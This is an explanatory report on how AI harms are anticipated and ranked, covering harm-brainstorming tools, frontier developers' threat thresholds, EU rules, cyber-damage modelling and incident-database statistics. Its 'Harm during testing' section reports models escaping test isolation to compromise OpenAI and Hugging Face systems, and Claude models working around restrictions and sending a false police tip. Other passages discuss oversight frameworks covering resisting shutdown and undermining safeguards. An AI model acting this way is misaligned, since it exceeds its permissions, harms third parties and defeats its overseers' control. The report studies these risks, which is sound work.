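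Risks that people thought of themselves were more often about society and long-term effects, while the AI mostly suggested problems with what the model could do. This difference matters for a companion chatbot because a user could gradually lose friendships without any technical fault. Teams mostly turned to the AI when they were stuck or short of time, and one participant said that time pressure made people less critical of its suggestions. It may be better for a team to write its own list of risks before consulting the AI.

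*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured whether reading short AI-written stories about health tools made people's answers about harms more varied. Among participants who did not read the stories, 79.1% of answers concerned privacy and well-being. Those who did read them spread their answers more evenly over 17 types of harm.

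This is useful if people had overlooked important harms, but a more even list isn't necessarily more accurate. A perfectly even list would give each type of harm about 6% of the answers. If privacy and well-being account for most of the harm from health apps, that list would be a worse prediction than the narrow one.

ECHO's results depend even more on the answers participants could choose from. The 251 students read short scenarios about biased AI in medical diagnosis or hiring, and chose up to two harms from a list. Unsurprisingly, they often chose damage to health in the medical scenarios and lost opportunities in the hiring ones. Tantalaki and colleagues left society-wide harms off the list because such harms are difficult to trace to particular design decisions. The students therefore could not report that flawed software might shut the same people out of work everywhere if many employers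 used it.

### Whether they rank harms well

After the Farsight sessions, seven researchers rated how likely and severe the listed harms were, with three people judging each harm. The average ratings did not change significantly after people used the tool. But agreement among the raters was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. The low agreement is also a reason to doubt rankings based on one person's judgement.

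ExploreGen gives each use a risk level, but it takes the levels from the EU AI Act, so it should usually rank a text-based companion chatbot below CV screening.

RiskLens rates likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and lets users change the ratings. In a study of 21 people, participants rated their own risk assessment plans higher after using it. They were more confident that they had considered a wider range of risks (4.24 out of 5) than that they had become better at prioritizing (3.52). The study had no control group and nobody else rated the plans, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the task.

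Looking for harms can also make people more comfortable with a product. In the brainstorming study, people in the chatbot teams that used AI felt less anxious about the chatbot than people in the teams that didn't, and were more willing to use it or recommend it to a friend or relative (2.74 against 1.97 out of 5). Perhaps the safeguards they had thought of reassured them. But the chatbot was imaginary and nobody had built the safeguards, so its risk had not changed.

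### What happened later

The user studies of Farsight, ECHO and the brainstorming tool could not show whether the suggested harms would occur, because the studies ended once people had given and rated their answers. RiskLens has been tested on later data, but that test did not check whether suggested harms occurred.

Tang and colleagues trained RiskLens on products and incidents from May 2023 to October 2024. They then tested it on 150 products from the following twenty months, finding a relevant past incident for each product once with RiskLens and once with a simple text comparison. GPT-4o, another AI model, chose the RiskLens incident over the other for 128 of the products (85%). The share for earlier products was almost the same (86%), so the method still worked on newer ones, at least as judged by GPT-4o.

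GPT-4o had also provided the relevance scores used to train RiskLens, so its preferences may have favoured RiskLens. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of 50 comparisons from the earlier test, which makes those preferences more credible. However, RiskLens could choose a very relevant past privacy leak for a product that never leaks data, so a relevant incident is not necessarily a correct prediction.

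The same data could support a more direct test. Researchers could have RiskLens suggest harms for products released by October 2024, using only incidents known by then, and compare its suggestions with the 1,688 incidents added later. Few of those incidents may involve the same products, so researchers might have to compare by type of product instead. To test the ranking, they would also need to know how widely people used each type.

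### New uses without past incidents

Searching past incidents works best when a new product resembles an old one. For an email marketing tool, RiskLens found a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. The connection is clear enough that a team could act on it before launch.

Searching for similar incidents helps less when a use has no close precedent. Before anyone had linked a chatbot to a death, a team searching for incidents similar to a companion chatbot might have found other chatbots that insulted users, invented facts or leaked conversations. The team could have fixed all of these problems and still missed the danger of emotional dependence. Even when the use is old, a search may miss harms that rarely make the news, such as unfair rejections by CV-screening software.

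RiskLens also returns five incidents by default, even if none is a close match. It shows a relevance score for each, but a hurried team may assume that five results cover the main risks. New products can also be difficult to categorise. The share of products classed as autonomous agents rose from 1% in the earlier data to 18% in the later data. GPT-4o fitted every later product into the existing categories, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show the categories were adequate.

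Matching incidents by how the harm happened would help. A companion chatbot and a social media feed that keeps showing self-harm posts to a distressed teenager are very different products, but both may cause harm by rewarding whatever holds the user's attention. After the user study, Tang and colleagues added features such as the type of harm and the cause of the failure. GPT-4o chose the expanded version over the text comparison 91% of the time, but they had also changed its judging criteria, so that figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 86%.

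Tools that rely on a language model don't need a matching incident, but they may still suggest mostly familiar problems. For a new use, STPA has the advantage of starting with the losses a team wants to prevent. The team could then search for incidents that match each cause it finds. In the chatbot example, searching for "managers reward longer use" could turn up cases involving social media or gambling apps that a search for "companion chatbot" would miss.

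## How AI developers choose which catastrophic threats to track

A company that builds a general-purpose model can't assess every use, because it doesn't know what its customers will do with the model. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, therefore rank the model's capabilities and the ways someone could use them to cause a disaster. They call a step-by-step account of how someone could do this a threat model.

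This approach catches dangers that a list of uses misses. The EU's high-risk list, for example, leaves out the biology assistant, but a developer can still test before release whether the model helps with the steps an attacker would need. Such a test shows only what an attacker could do. A risk estimate also depends on how many people want to attack, which the test doesn't measure.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that most of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for new safeguards. The companies read one another's work. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria. As with the legal lists,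 twelve similar policies are therefore much weaker evidence than twelve independent judgements would be.

### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most explicit rule for choosing threats. The company tracks a capability most closely if its risk meets all five conditions in the table. "Severe harm" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The last two columns apply the conditions to two of the example uses.

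| Condition | What it requires | Biology research assistant | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Yes, through a pathogen that spreads | Easy to show for one death, hard for thousands |
| Measurable | Tests that closely follow the potential for harm | Partly, through questions and laboratory tasks | Yes, through test conversations |
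| Severe | A plausible threat model that reaches the severity threshold | Yes | Only if deaths across all users count together |
| Net new | An outcome that people could not achieve in the same way with the tools of 2021 | Yes, if it lets novices do what only experts could | Doubtful, since websites already encouraged self-harm |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot feasibly repair | Yes | Yes for a death, less clearly for growing isolation |

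CV screening would fail more clearly, because unfair screening existed before these models and an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant. Even the outbreak that killed 1,000 people in the invented table of expected harms would fall just short of "thousands".

The fixed date of 2021 prevents a threat from dropping off the list because last year's model already made it possible. OpenAI may still lower its safeguard requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, provided that it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also takes rival models into account. Each company could reasonably conclude that its own release adds little danger, while the combined danger from all of them keeps growing.

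Three areas met OpenAI's conditions in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" for a model that significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm and "Critical" for one that opens a new route. For biological and chemical weapons, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents, or carry out the whole process itself through connected equipment.

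### The threats OpenAI moved down

The same revision removed persuasion and moved several other threats to a lower class called "research categories", where OpenAI studies a danger but does not yet set full thresholds.

OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needs society-wide solutions. It kept a ban on using its products to manipulate political views and continued to study how its models affect users' emotional well-being. But the framework no longer included a threshold for such effects that could delay a release.

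OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons down for different reasons. It judged the danger to be small because a working bomb requires classified knowledge, specialised equipment and nuclear material that is very hard to get. It also could not fully study the threat outside a classified setting. The order of the categories therefore reflects what a private company can test as well as how dangerous each threat is.

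OpenAI also split up an older category, "model autonomy". It kept AI research on the main list but moved two other sets of abilities to the research categories because it considered their threat models too immature. The first was acting for long periods without direction, and the second was self-copying and resisting shutdown. The ability to undermine safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or software overseeing a model, also became a research category.

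### Google and Anthropic

Google starts with the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities a model would need to follow each one. It calls these abilities a "critical capability level" and sets such levels for four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research together with misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

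Google kept two threats that OpenAI had moved down or removed, though it calls its work on manipulation exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach the manipulation level, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI used a similar argument to justify leaving persuasion out.

Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed its definitions to single out the threats that need the strictest treatment. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, "tracked capability levels", for harm that is significant but not severe, so that a threat can get attention before it could kill thousands of people. One level covers help with weapons for a smaller attack. Another covers models that understand their surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

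Anthropic has changed its thresholds more often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy up to May 2026. The changes include a new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that follows the threat model more closely. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4. Since February, Anthropic has also published risk reports on its deployed models. In the August report, *Risk Report* (2026), the company describes a threat model for misaligned models in high-stakes settings and defends eight claims about it, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

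All three companies track AI-assisted AI research, but they define the danger differently:

| Company | Threshold for AI-assisted research |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The effect of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Full automation, shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |
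| Google, lower level | AI use has made progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Google, higher level | AI can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost |
| Anthropic, April 2026 wording | Overall AI capabilities improve at twice the 2018–2024 rate |

The companies can therefore agree on the facts and still reach different answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research in October. In November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that, based on the progress it expected, it had met its threshold, which it has revised since April.

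### How the EU Code of Practice finds systemic risks

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, and requires their providers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The headings of Google's October report match all four.

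Providers must also use information about the model, similar models and past incidents to list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then decide which of these risks are systemic, based on features such as how quickly a harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. For each systemic risk, they write scenarios showing how the harm could occur.

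This open search makes the Code more flexible than Annex III. If companion chatbots were worsening the mental health of many users, a provider could treat that as a systemic risk to public health without waiting for lawmakers to add a category. But the provider first decides which risks to list, and a longer list means more work for it.

The Code's four fixed risks limit that discretion. A provider following the Code must include manipulation even if it doesn't meet OpenAI's five conditions. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework that explains how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

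### Estimating the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks

Developers use thresholds to decide when to act, but thresholds don't estimate how much harm to expect. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues tried to estimate that harm by building nine models of different kinds of attack. Each model divides the attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The estimates came from a Delphi study and from language models acting as experts. The team then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to find the spread of possible results.

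A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a model works. It covers one kind of attack on businesses over one year. The figures in brackets are 90% ranges.

| Factor | Without AI | Multiplied by, because of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 (100 to 400) | 1.5 (1 to 2.25) |
| Attempts per group | 10 (5 to 20) | 2 (1 to 4) |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% (2.5% to 10%) | 1.2 (1 to 1.44) |
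| Damage per success | $2 million ($0.5 million to $8 million) | 1.1 (1 to 1.21) |

Without AI, the middle figures give 200 × 10 × 5% = 100 successful attacks at $2 million each, or $200 million in damage. With AI, they give 300 × 20 × 6% = 360 successful attacks at $2.2 million each, or $792 million. Damage almost quadruples even though no single factor more than doubles.

Multiplying all the low figures, and then all the high ones, would give a range from about $6 million to $100 billion. That is far too wide, because eight independent guesses are very unlikely to be at the same extreme together. If each factor follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the ranges combine as follows:

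ln K = √(Σ (ln k)²)

k is each factor's upper figure divided by its middle figure, and K is the same ratio for the result. K is about 7.5, so the 90% range for damage with AI is about $110 million to $5.9 billion. The same calculation for the four AI effects alone gives a K of 2.3, so AI multiplies the damage by about 4, with a range of 1.7 to 9.1.

The average matters more than the median for ranking because it accounts for the small chance of a very bad year. Average damage is about $1.7 billion with AI and $370 million without it, so AI adds about $1.3 billion in expected damage.

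About five-sixths of the uncertainty, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the figures for cybercrime without AI. Even if a developer tested its model perfectly, it would still not know the total damage to within a factor of six in either direction. Better crime statistics would narrow the range more than another capability test would.

The assumption that the factors are independent is also doubtful. AI may attract less skilled attackers, who fail more often. If AI multiplied the success rate by 0.8 instead of 1.2, total damage would rise by a factor of about 2.6 instead of 4. The model would also need to lower the success rate or the damage to account for defenders' use of AI.

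### Cyberattacks after the warnings

OpenAI listed cybersecurity in its first framework, in December 2023. This was early, but the security company SlashNext had already reported in July that criminals were selling a chatbot called WormGPT for use in fraud. The listing therefore suggests that OpenAI expected a small problem to grow, more than that it foresaw a new one.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

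This closely matches the danger OpenAI described for its High threshold, that AI would automate and scale up existing kinds of attack. In the invented model, it corresponds mainly to more attackers and more attempts. The agency's account does not support the more dramatic prediction for the Critical threshold, in which a model finds unknown flaws across many well-defended systems and one attacker causes a catastrophe. It also lacks the counts needed to measure how much total damage has risen.

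A developer's threshold applies only to its own models, so it can't prevent an attack that uses someone else's cheap open model. Developers can do more about resold access, since they can check who their customers are and close suspicious accounts.

A model has since reached the capability behind the Critical prediction. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it was developing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the threshold. The framework had named this specific ability more than a year before a model reached it. That counts as a success in forecasting what AI could do, which is different from forecasting harm.

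OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was more useful for warning of Critical models than for planning the response to them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out that response. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. When Astra approached the Critical threshold, the company paused work that did not meet its new security rules and continued other work under tighter controls.

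### The evidence on biological weapons

All three companies list biology as a threat, although no mass-casualty biological attack made with AI's help is publicly known. OpenAI has prepared for one anyway, strengthening safeguards and bringing in outside experts in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

Experiments provide some evidence about whether AI would help an attacker. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the research organisation RAND had teams plan an imaginary attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. But the experiment tested only the planning stage of an attack, and the models of that time were far weaker than today's.

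*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience do practical work. Its 153 participants attempted harmless tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with just the internet. Those figures represent roughly four and five people, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate disadvantage from AI. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

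The experiments give reason to doubt that the models of 2024 and mid-2025 turned novices into capable attackers. They provide less information about the models of late 2026, or about how AI might help people with laboratory skills. The lack of attacks can't settle the question either, since safeguards may have worked or very few people may have tried. Forecasters' estimates of the biological risk depend on much the same evidence.

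### Harm during testing

Most rankings start with a product that someone plans to put into use. Canada's form covers the decisions a system will support, and the EU's list is based on the provider's intended purpose. In 2026, however, models caused problems before they were put into use, while their developers were testing them.

The most serious case became public in the summer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

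Anthropic reported more cases in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and criticised the two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported it, according to *Fortune*. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

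Haiku 4.5 was a small model, already well behind the frontier. A capability threshold would probably not have flagged it, because submitting a web form takes little skill. The danger came from giving a model access to real websites without reliable limits on what it could do there.

The frameworks also addressed internal use. OpenAI warned in its 2025 document that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might bypass isolation and monitoring, which could undermine the company's control of other risks. It required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cyber capability. Google's framework covers high-risk internal deployments, and Anthropic judged in its August report that misaligned models were more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal than external use.

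OpenAI had placed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards in its lower class of threats, and both seem close to what happened at Hugging Face. It had also ranked its own computing work by risk. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring had focused on internal deployments and major training runs, which the company thought most dangerous, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Afterwards, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, extended its monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It estimated that the monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored, which helps explain why a company would want to monitor only the runs it considers most dangerous.

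*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identified a weakness in this reasoning two years earlier. A developer lists the ways a model could cause harm, designs a safer substitute task for each, and concludes that the model is safe if it fails the tasks. The conclusion holds only if the list is complete. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify that assumption for human attackers, whose methods experts can study. They see no good way to justify it for a model acting on its own, because the model may notice routes that people have missed. They want developers to state and defend such assumptions, and Anthropic's August report includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" among its eight claims. Stating the claim lets outsiders challenge it, but the October cases show that it is hard to defend.

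### Threats without precedent, and threats without a test

The best argument for tracking a threat that has never occurred is that the first case could kill thousands of people. OpenAI makes this argument in a footnote, where it calls past experience an important source of information but adds that new risks may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". Safeguards also take time to build, so a company that starts after the first attack may not have them ready before another.

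A threat can be worth guarding against even if it is very unlikely. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safeguard costs $20 million a year and halves the chance of an outbreak that would cost $100 billion. The safeguard is worth paying for if the yearly chance of the outbreak without it is above 1 in 2,500. But experience so far can't show whether the true chance is 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000, so a developer could use the same reasoning to justify spending on almost any disaster it can imagine. It needs another way to choose between threats, such as testing whether a model can complete the individual steps each one would require.

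Critics worry that this favours disasters that are dramatic and easy to test. OpenAI's conditions do favour both, because they exclude harm below a very high threshold and threats without good tests. A model that made a million people slightly more isolated would not meet the severity threshold, even if researchers could easily measure the effect. The nuclear category partly failed the testing requirement, because private researchers can't see the classified information.

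OpenAI answers that other safety teams and policies handle lesser harms, and that a high threshold gives the worst risks the attention they deserve. This division of labour is reasonable if the other teams have enough staff and the authority to delay a release. The framework alone can't show whether they do. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT performed poorly in conversations about suicide and self-harm until mid-2025, which suggests that safety work in this area lacked the staff or authority it needed. Proving that work on catastrophic threats crowded it out would require more evidence, such as how many people and how much testing time each received.

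Dropping the demand for measurement would create a different problem, because a threshold that nobody can test is easy to ignore. Even testable thresholds become harder to apply as models improve. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that new models had crossed its AI research threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it had promised at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 that February, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. A developer could likewise publish what it knows about each new model's risk of causing emotional dependence or enabling political manipulation, and explain why it thinks the remaining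 risk is acceptable, without waiting for an agreed test.

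## Where recorded incidents fall across the legal risk tiers

Developers' threat models mostly concern disasters that have never happened, so there is little to check them against. The EU's risk tiers are easier to check because they cover ordinary products, and public databases now list well over a thousand incidents involving AI. If the tiers predict harm, high-risk systems should make up a larger share of incidents than of AI systems overall.

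### The incident databases

Researchers mainly use three databases. The public and specialists submit press reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors review them. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an open collection of more than 2,200 incidents covered by the media, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). The OECD's monitor uses software to sort news articles into events. It labels an event a hazard if most of the articles about it describe a hazard, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

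The databases differ on whether near misses count as incidents, and each also needs a way to tell when several articles describe the same event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pooled records from all three databases. When it was unclear whether records described the same event, it kept them separate, accepting possible duplicates to avoid losing an incident through a mistaken merge.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. This count is a poor guide to when the harm happened, because new entries can describe older events, as Atherton noted of some in the previous batch.

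### How the MIT tracker assigns a tier

The MIT AI Incident Tracker places each entry in the AI Incident Database in one of four EU tiers (unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk). *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), by the tracker's developer, describes the method. A language model summarises each incident's reports and sorts the harms by type. It then rates severity in a separate step, without seeing the original reports, because commentary in them had led to errors. The tool records a short reason for each decision so that people can check it.

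An incident's legal risk tier depends on the kind of system involved, not on how severe the incident was. A CV screener wrongly rejecting one applicant therefore counts as a high-risk incident, while a voice-cloning scam that costs a company millions usually does not.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents. The current shares come from the Initiative, and the earlier ones from its *Risk Classification Overview*.

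| Tier | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 3% | 5% |
| High-risk | 35% | 26% |
| Outside both | 62% | 69% |

### Why the shares moved

Deepfakes and fraud probably explain part of the change. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents, and the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often involved. Since then, deepfake video has appeared in more incidents than all three combined, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). Annex III covers many uses of facial recognition but has no entry for scams, and the Act's main rule for deepfakes is a duty to label them.

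However, new entries alone are unlikely to explain the fall in the high-risk share from 35% to 26%. The earlier version attributed 426 incidents, or 35% of the total, to malicious actors, so it must have covered about 1,220 incidents. Roughly 430 of those were high-risk. The current version covers about 380 more incidents but has only about 416 high-risk ones in total. Unless almost none of the new incidents involved a high-risk system, the tool must have moved some older incidents out of the high-risk tier.

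The number of incidents in the prohibited tier rose from about 37 to 80. It could rise again without any new harm, because applying the new ban on AI-made intimate images to older deepfake incidents would move some of them into that tier.

### How reliable the labels are

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of the labels. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents separately and then settled their differences. Their initial agreement on the EU tier was 0.56, where 1 is perfect. Eight language models classified the same incidents, and four of them agreed with the reviewers' final answers less often than chance would predict.

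The team then asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' explanations and suggest clearer instructions. With those instructions, Opus 4.6 agreed with the reviewers at least as well as they had agreed with each other. But the team tested the instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them, so the result may not hold for the other 1,590. The 5% and 26% figures were already online in May, before the team improved the instructions, and in June the team still planned to reclassify the whole database.

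Labeling errors distort the overall shares less if they cancel out. In the pilot, 57% of the errors put an incident in too low a tier and 43% in too high a tier. If the tracker mislabeled 30% of incidents in the same proportions, and every error moved an incident across the lower edge of the high-risk tier, the true high-risk share would be about 30% instead of 26%. That difference is modest for such a high error rate, but ten incidents are too few to establish how errors split between the two directions.

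News reports are particularly hard to classify because they often omit the system's intended purpose, on which EU classification mainly depends. Language models do much better when they have that information. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested a model on invented cases that specified the system's type, field, input data and intended use. The model's F1 score was 0.87 for prohibited cases and 0.85 for high-risk ones. F1 reaches 1 only if a classifier finds every case in a category and includes no others. The model had more trouble separating limited from minimal risk, but those errors do not affect the high-risk share.

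### A larger collection with different news sources

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also assigned EU tiers, but to a much larger collection. They used software to group 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. Only about 2% of the reports came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and two-thirds came from a commercial archive of Chinese news, so the collection is largely independent of the tracker's.

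RiskNet's labels are too unreliable to confirm or refute the 26%. Zhang and colleagues chart the tier shares without giving the figures, and the model they used chose the right tier only 54% of the time in a test. The experts who prepared the test labels agreed with one another much better, scoring 0.74 on a scale like the tracker's, but they were reviewing a language model's suggestions, which may have made their answers more alike.

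RiskNet shows how much the choice of news sources affects which incidents get recorded. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up about 12% of its incidents, compared with about 27% in the earlier version of the tracker. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm made up 18% of RiskNet's incidents. The share of incidents in each legal risk tier could therefore differ greatly between the two collections, even if every incident were classified correctly.

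### Calculating the lift

A high-risk share of 26% may look like a failure, since most incidents fell outside the tier. But if only 5% of AI systems are high-risk, they cause far more than their share of incidents. If half of all systems are high-risk, they cause far less. Lift puts a number on the comparison:

lift = 26% ÷ share of systems that are high-risk

The best-known estimate of the share of AI systems that are high-risk is the European Commission's 5% to 15%. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) repeated the range without mentioning that lawmakers had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, quoted a passage from the Commission's background study that assumed high-risk systems made up 10% of AI investment, but called the real proportion unknown. The table also includes the range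 from appliedAI's classification of 106 business systems.

| Assumed high-risk share of systems | Basis | Lift, current version | Lift, earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Commission, low end | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| 10% | Background study (share of investment) | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 15% | Commission, high end | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 18% | appliedAI, if no unclear system is high-risk | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 58% | appliedAI, if every unclear system is high-risk | 0.4 | 0.6 |

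If the Commission's estimate of the share of AI systems that are high-risk is right, these systems appear in about 1.7 to 5 times as many incidents as their numbers alone would predict. If banned systems are also rare, the average high-risk system accounts for about two to seven times as many incidents as the average system outside both tiers. But if 26% of systems are high-risk, which is well within appliedAI's range, high-risk systems appear in only about as many incidents as their numbers would predict.

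The Commission's estimate has other problems as a denominator. It was made before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the spread of general-purpose chatbots and image generators may have changed the mix of systems. It covers the share of applications in the EU, while the databases cover incidents worldwide. It also counts each application once regardless of how much people use it, so a chatbot with a billion users counts the same as a hiring tool that one company uses.

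The lift also does not measure how well the list predicted later harm, because the 26% includes incidents from before the Commission published its first draft in April 2021. The high-risk share of later incidents might well be lower, because deepfakes and scams have become much more common.

How heavily fraud should count against the list depends on the list's purpose. The Act places duties on companies that sell AI for particular purposes, which can't do much about a criminal who uses an ordinary voice generator to impersonate a chief executive. In the earlier version of the tracker, about 790 incidents did not involve malicious actors. At most about 54% of these were high-risk, and the share would be lower if some malicious uses were also high-risk. The list could therefore be a reasonable guide to which products need regulation even if it is a poor guide to where AI does harm overall.

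### Severe incidents

All these calculations give a fatal accident the same weight as an embarrassing chatbot reply. A list designed to catch the worst harms should do better when only severe incidents are counted. Users can filter the tracker's charts by severity and tier, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's written findings don't include each tier's share of severe incidents, which is needed to calculate a separate lift for them.

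Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of the 1,600 incidents were severe and that 80 of those involved high-risk systems. The high-risk share of severe incidents would be 40%, a lift of 2.7 to 8 on the Commission's range. Among the other 1,400 incidents, the high-risk share would be 24%. The difference between the two shares would show that incidents involving high-risk systems were more often severe, without requiring an estimate of how many systems are in use.

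The answer would still depend on unreliable severity ratings. Agreement between the pilot's two reviewers was only 0.31 on severity, well below their agreement on the tier. Mylius's earlier spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had ratings that differed from a human's by one or two points.

### What the news misses

Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the rise in reported incidents partly reflects closer media attention. The OECD found that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to get more coverage than before. Mengesha and colleagues treat harm totals based on database entries as a lower bound because many harms never reach the news.

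If some kinds of incident are more likely to reach the news than others, that affects the lift. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents and found malicious use in 198 of them, often involving deepfakes. They warn that databases may contain too many sensational cases that the public easily understands, such as deepfake impersonations, and too few cases in which people conceal their use of AI.

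High-risk incidents may be underreported because victims of unfair hiring or credit software often can't detect the harm. If incidents outside the high-risk tier were five times as likely to enter the database, high-risk systems would cause about 64% of actual incidents, not 26%, and the lift would be between 4 and 13.

But high-risk incidents could also be over-represented in the database, because journalists and campaigners have investigated policing, hiring and welfare software for years, which is partly why these uses are on the list. If high-risk incidents are twice as likely as others to enter the database, their true share is only about 15%. The lift would then be between 1 and 3, so the list might do no better than chance. We cannot tell from the news databases which adjustment is closer to the truth.

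### What mandatory reports could add

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one aim. Its examples of reportable incidents include discriminatory hiring software and credit scoring that excludes people from certain areas, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. A provider with data on thousands of applicants is much more likely to find such harms than any one victim is.

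Mandatory reports would also make incident rates easier to calculate. Providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database, so regulators could divide the number of serious incidents by the number of registered systems. If they also collected figures on use, they could compare hiring tools with credit-scoring tools by incidents per person assessed.

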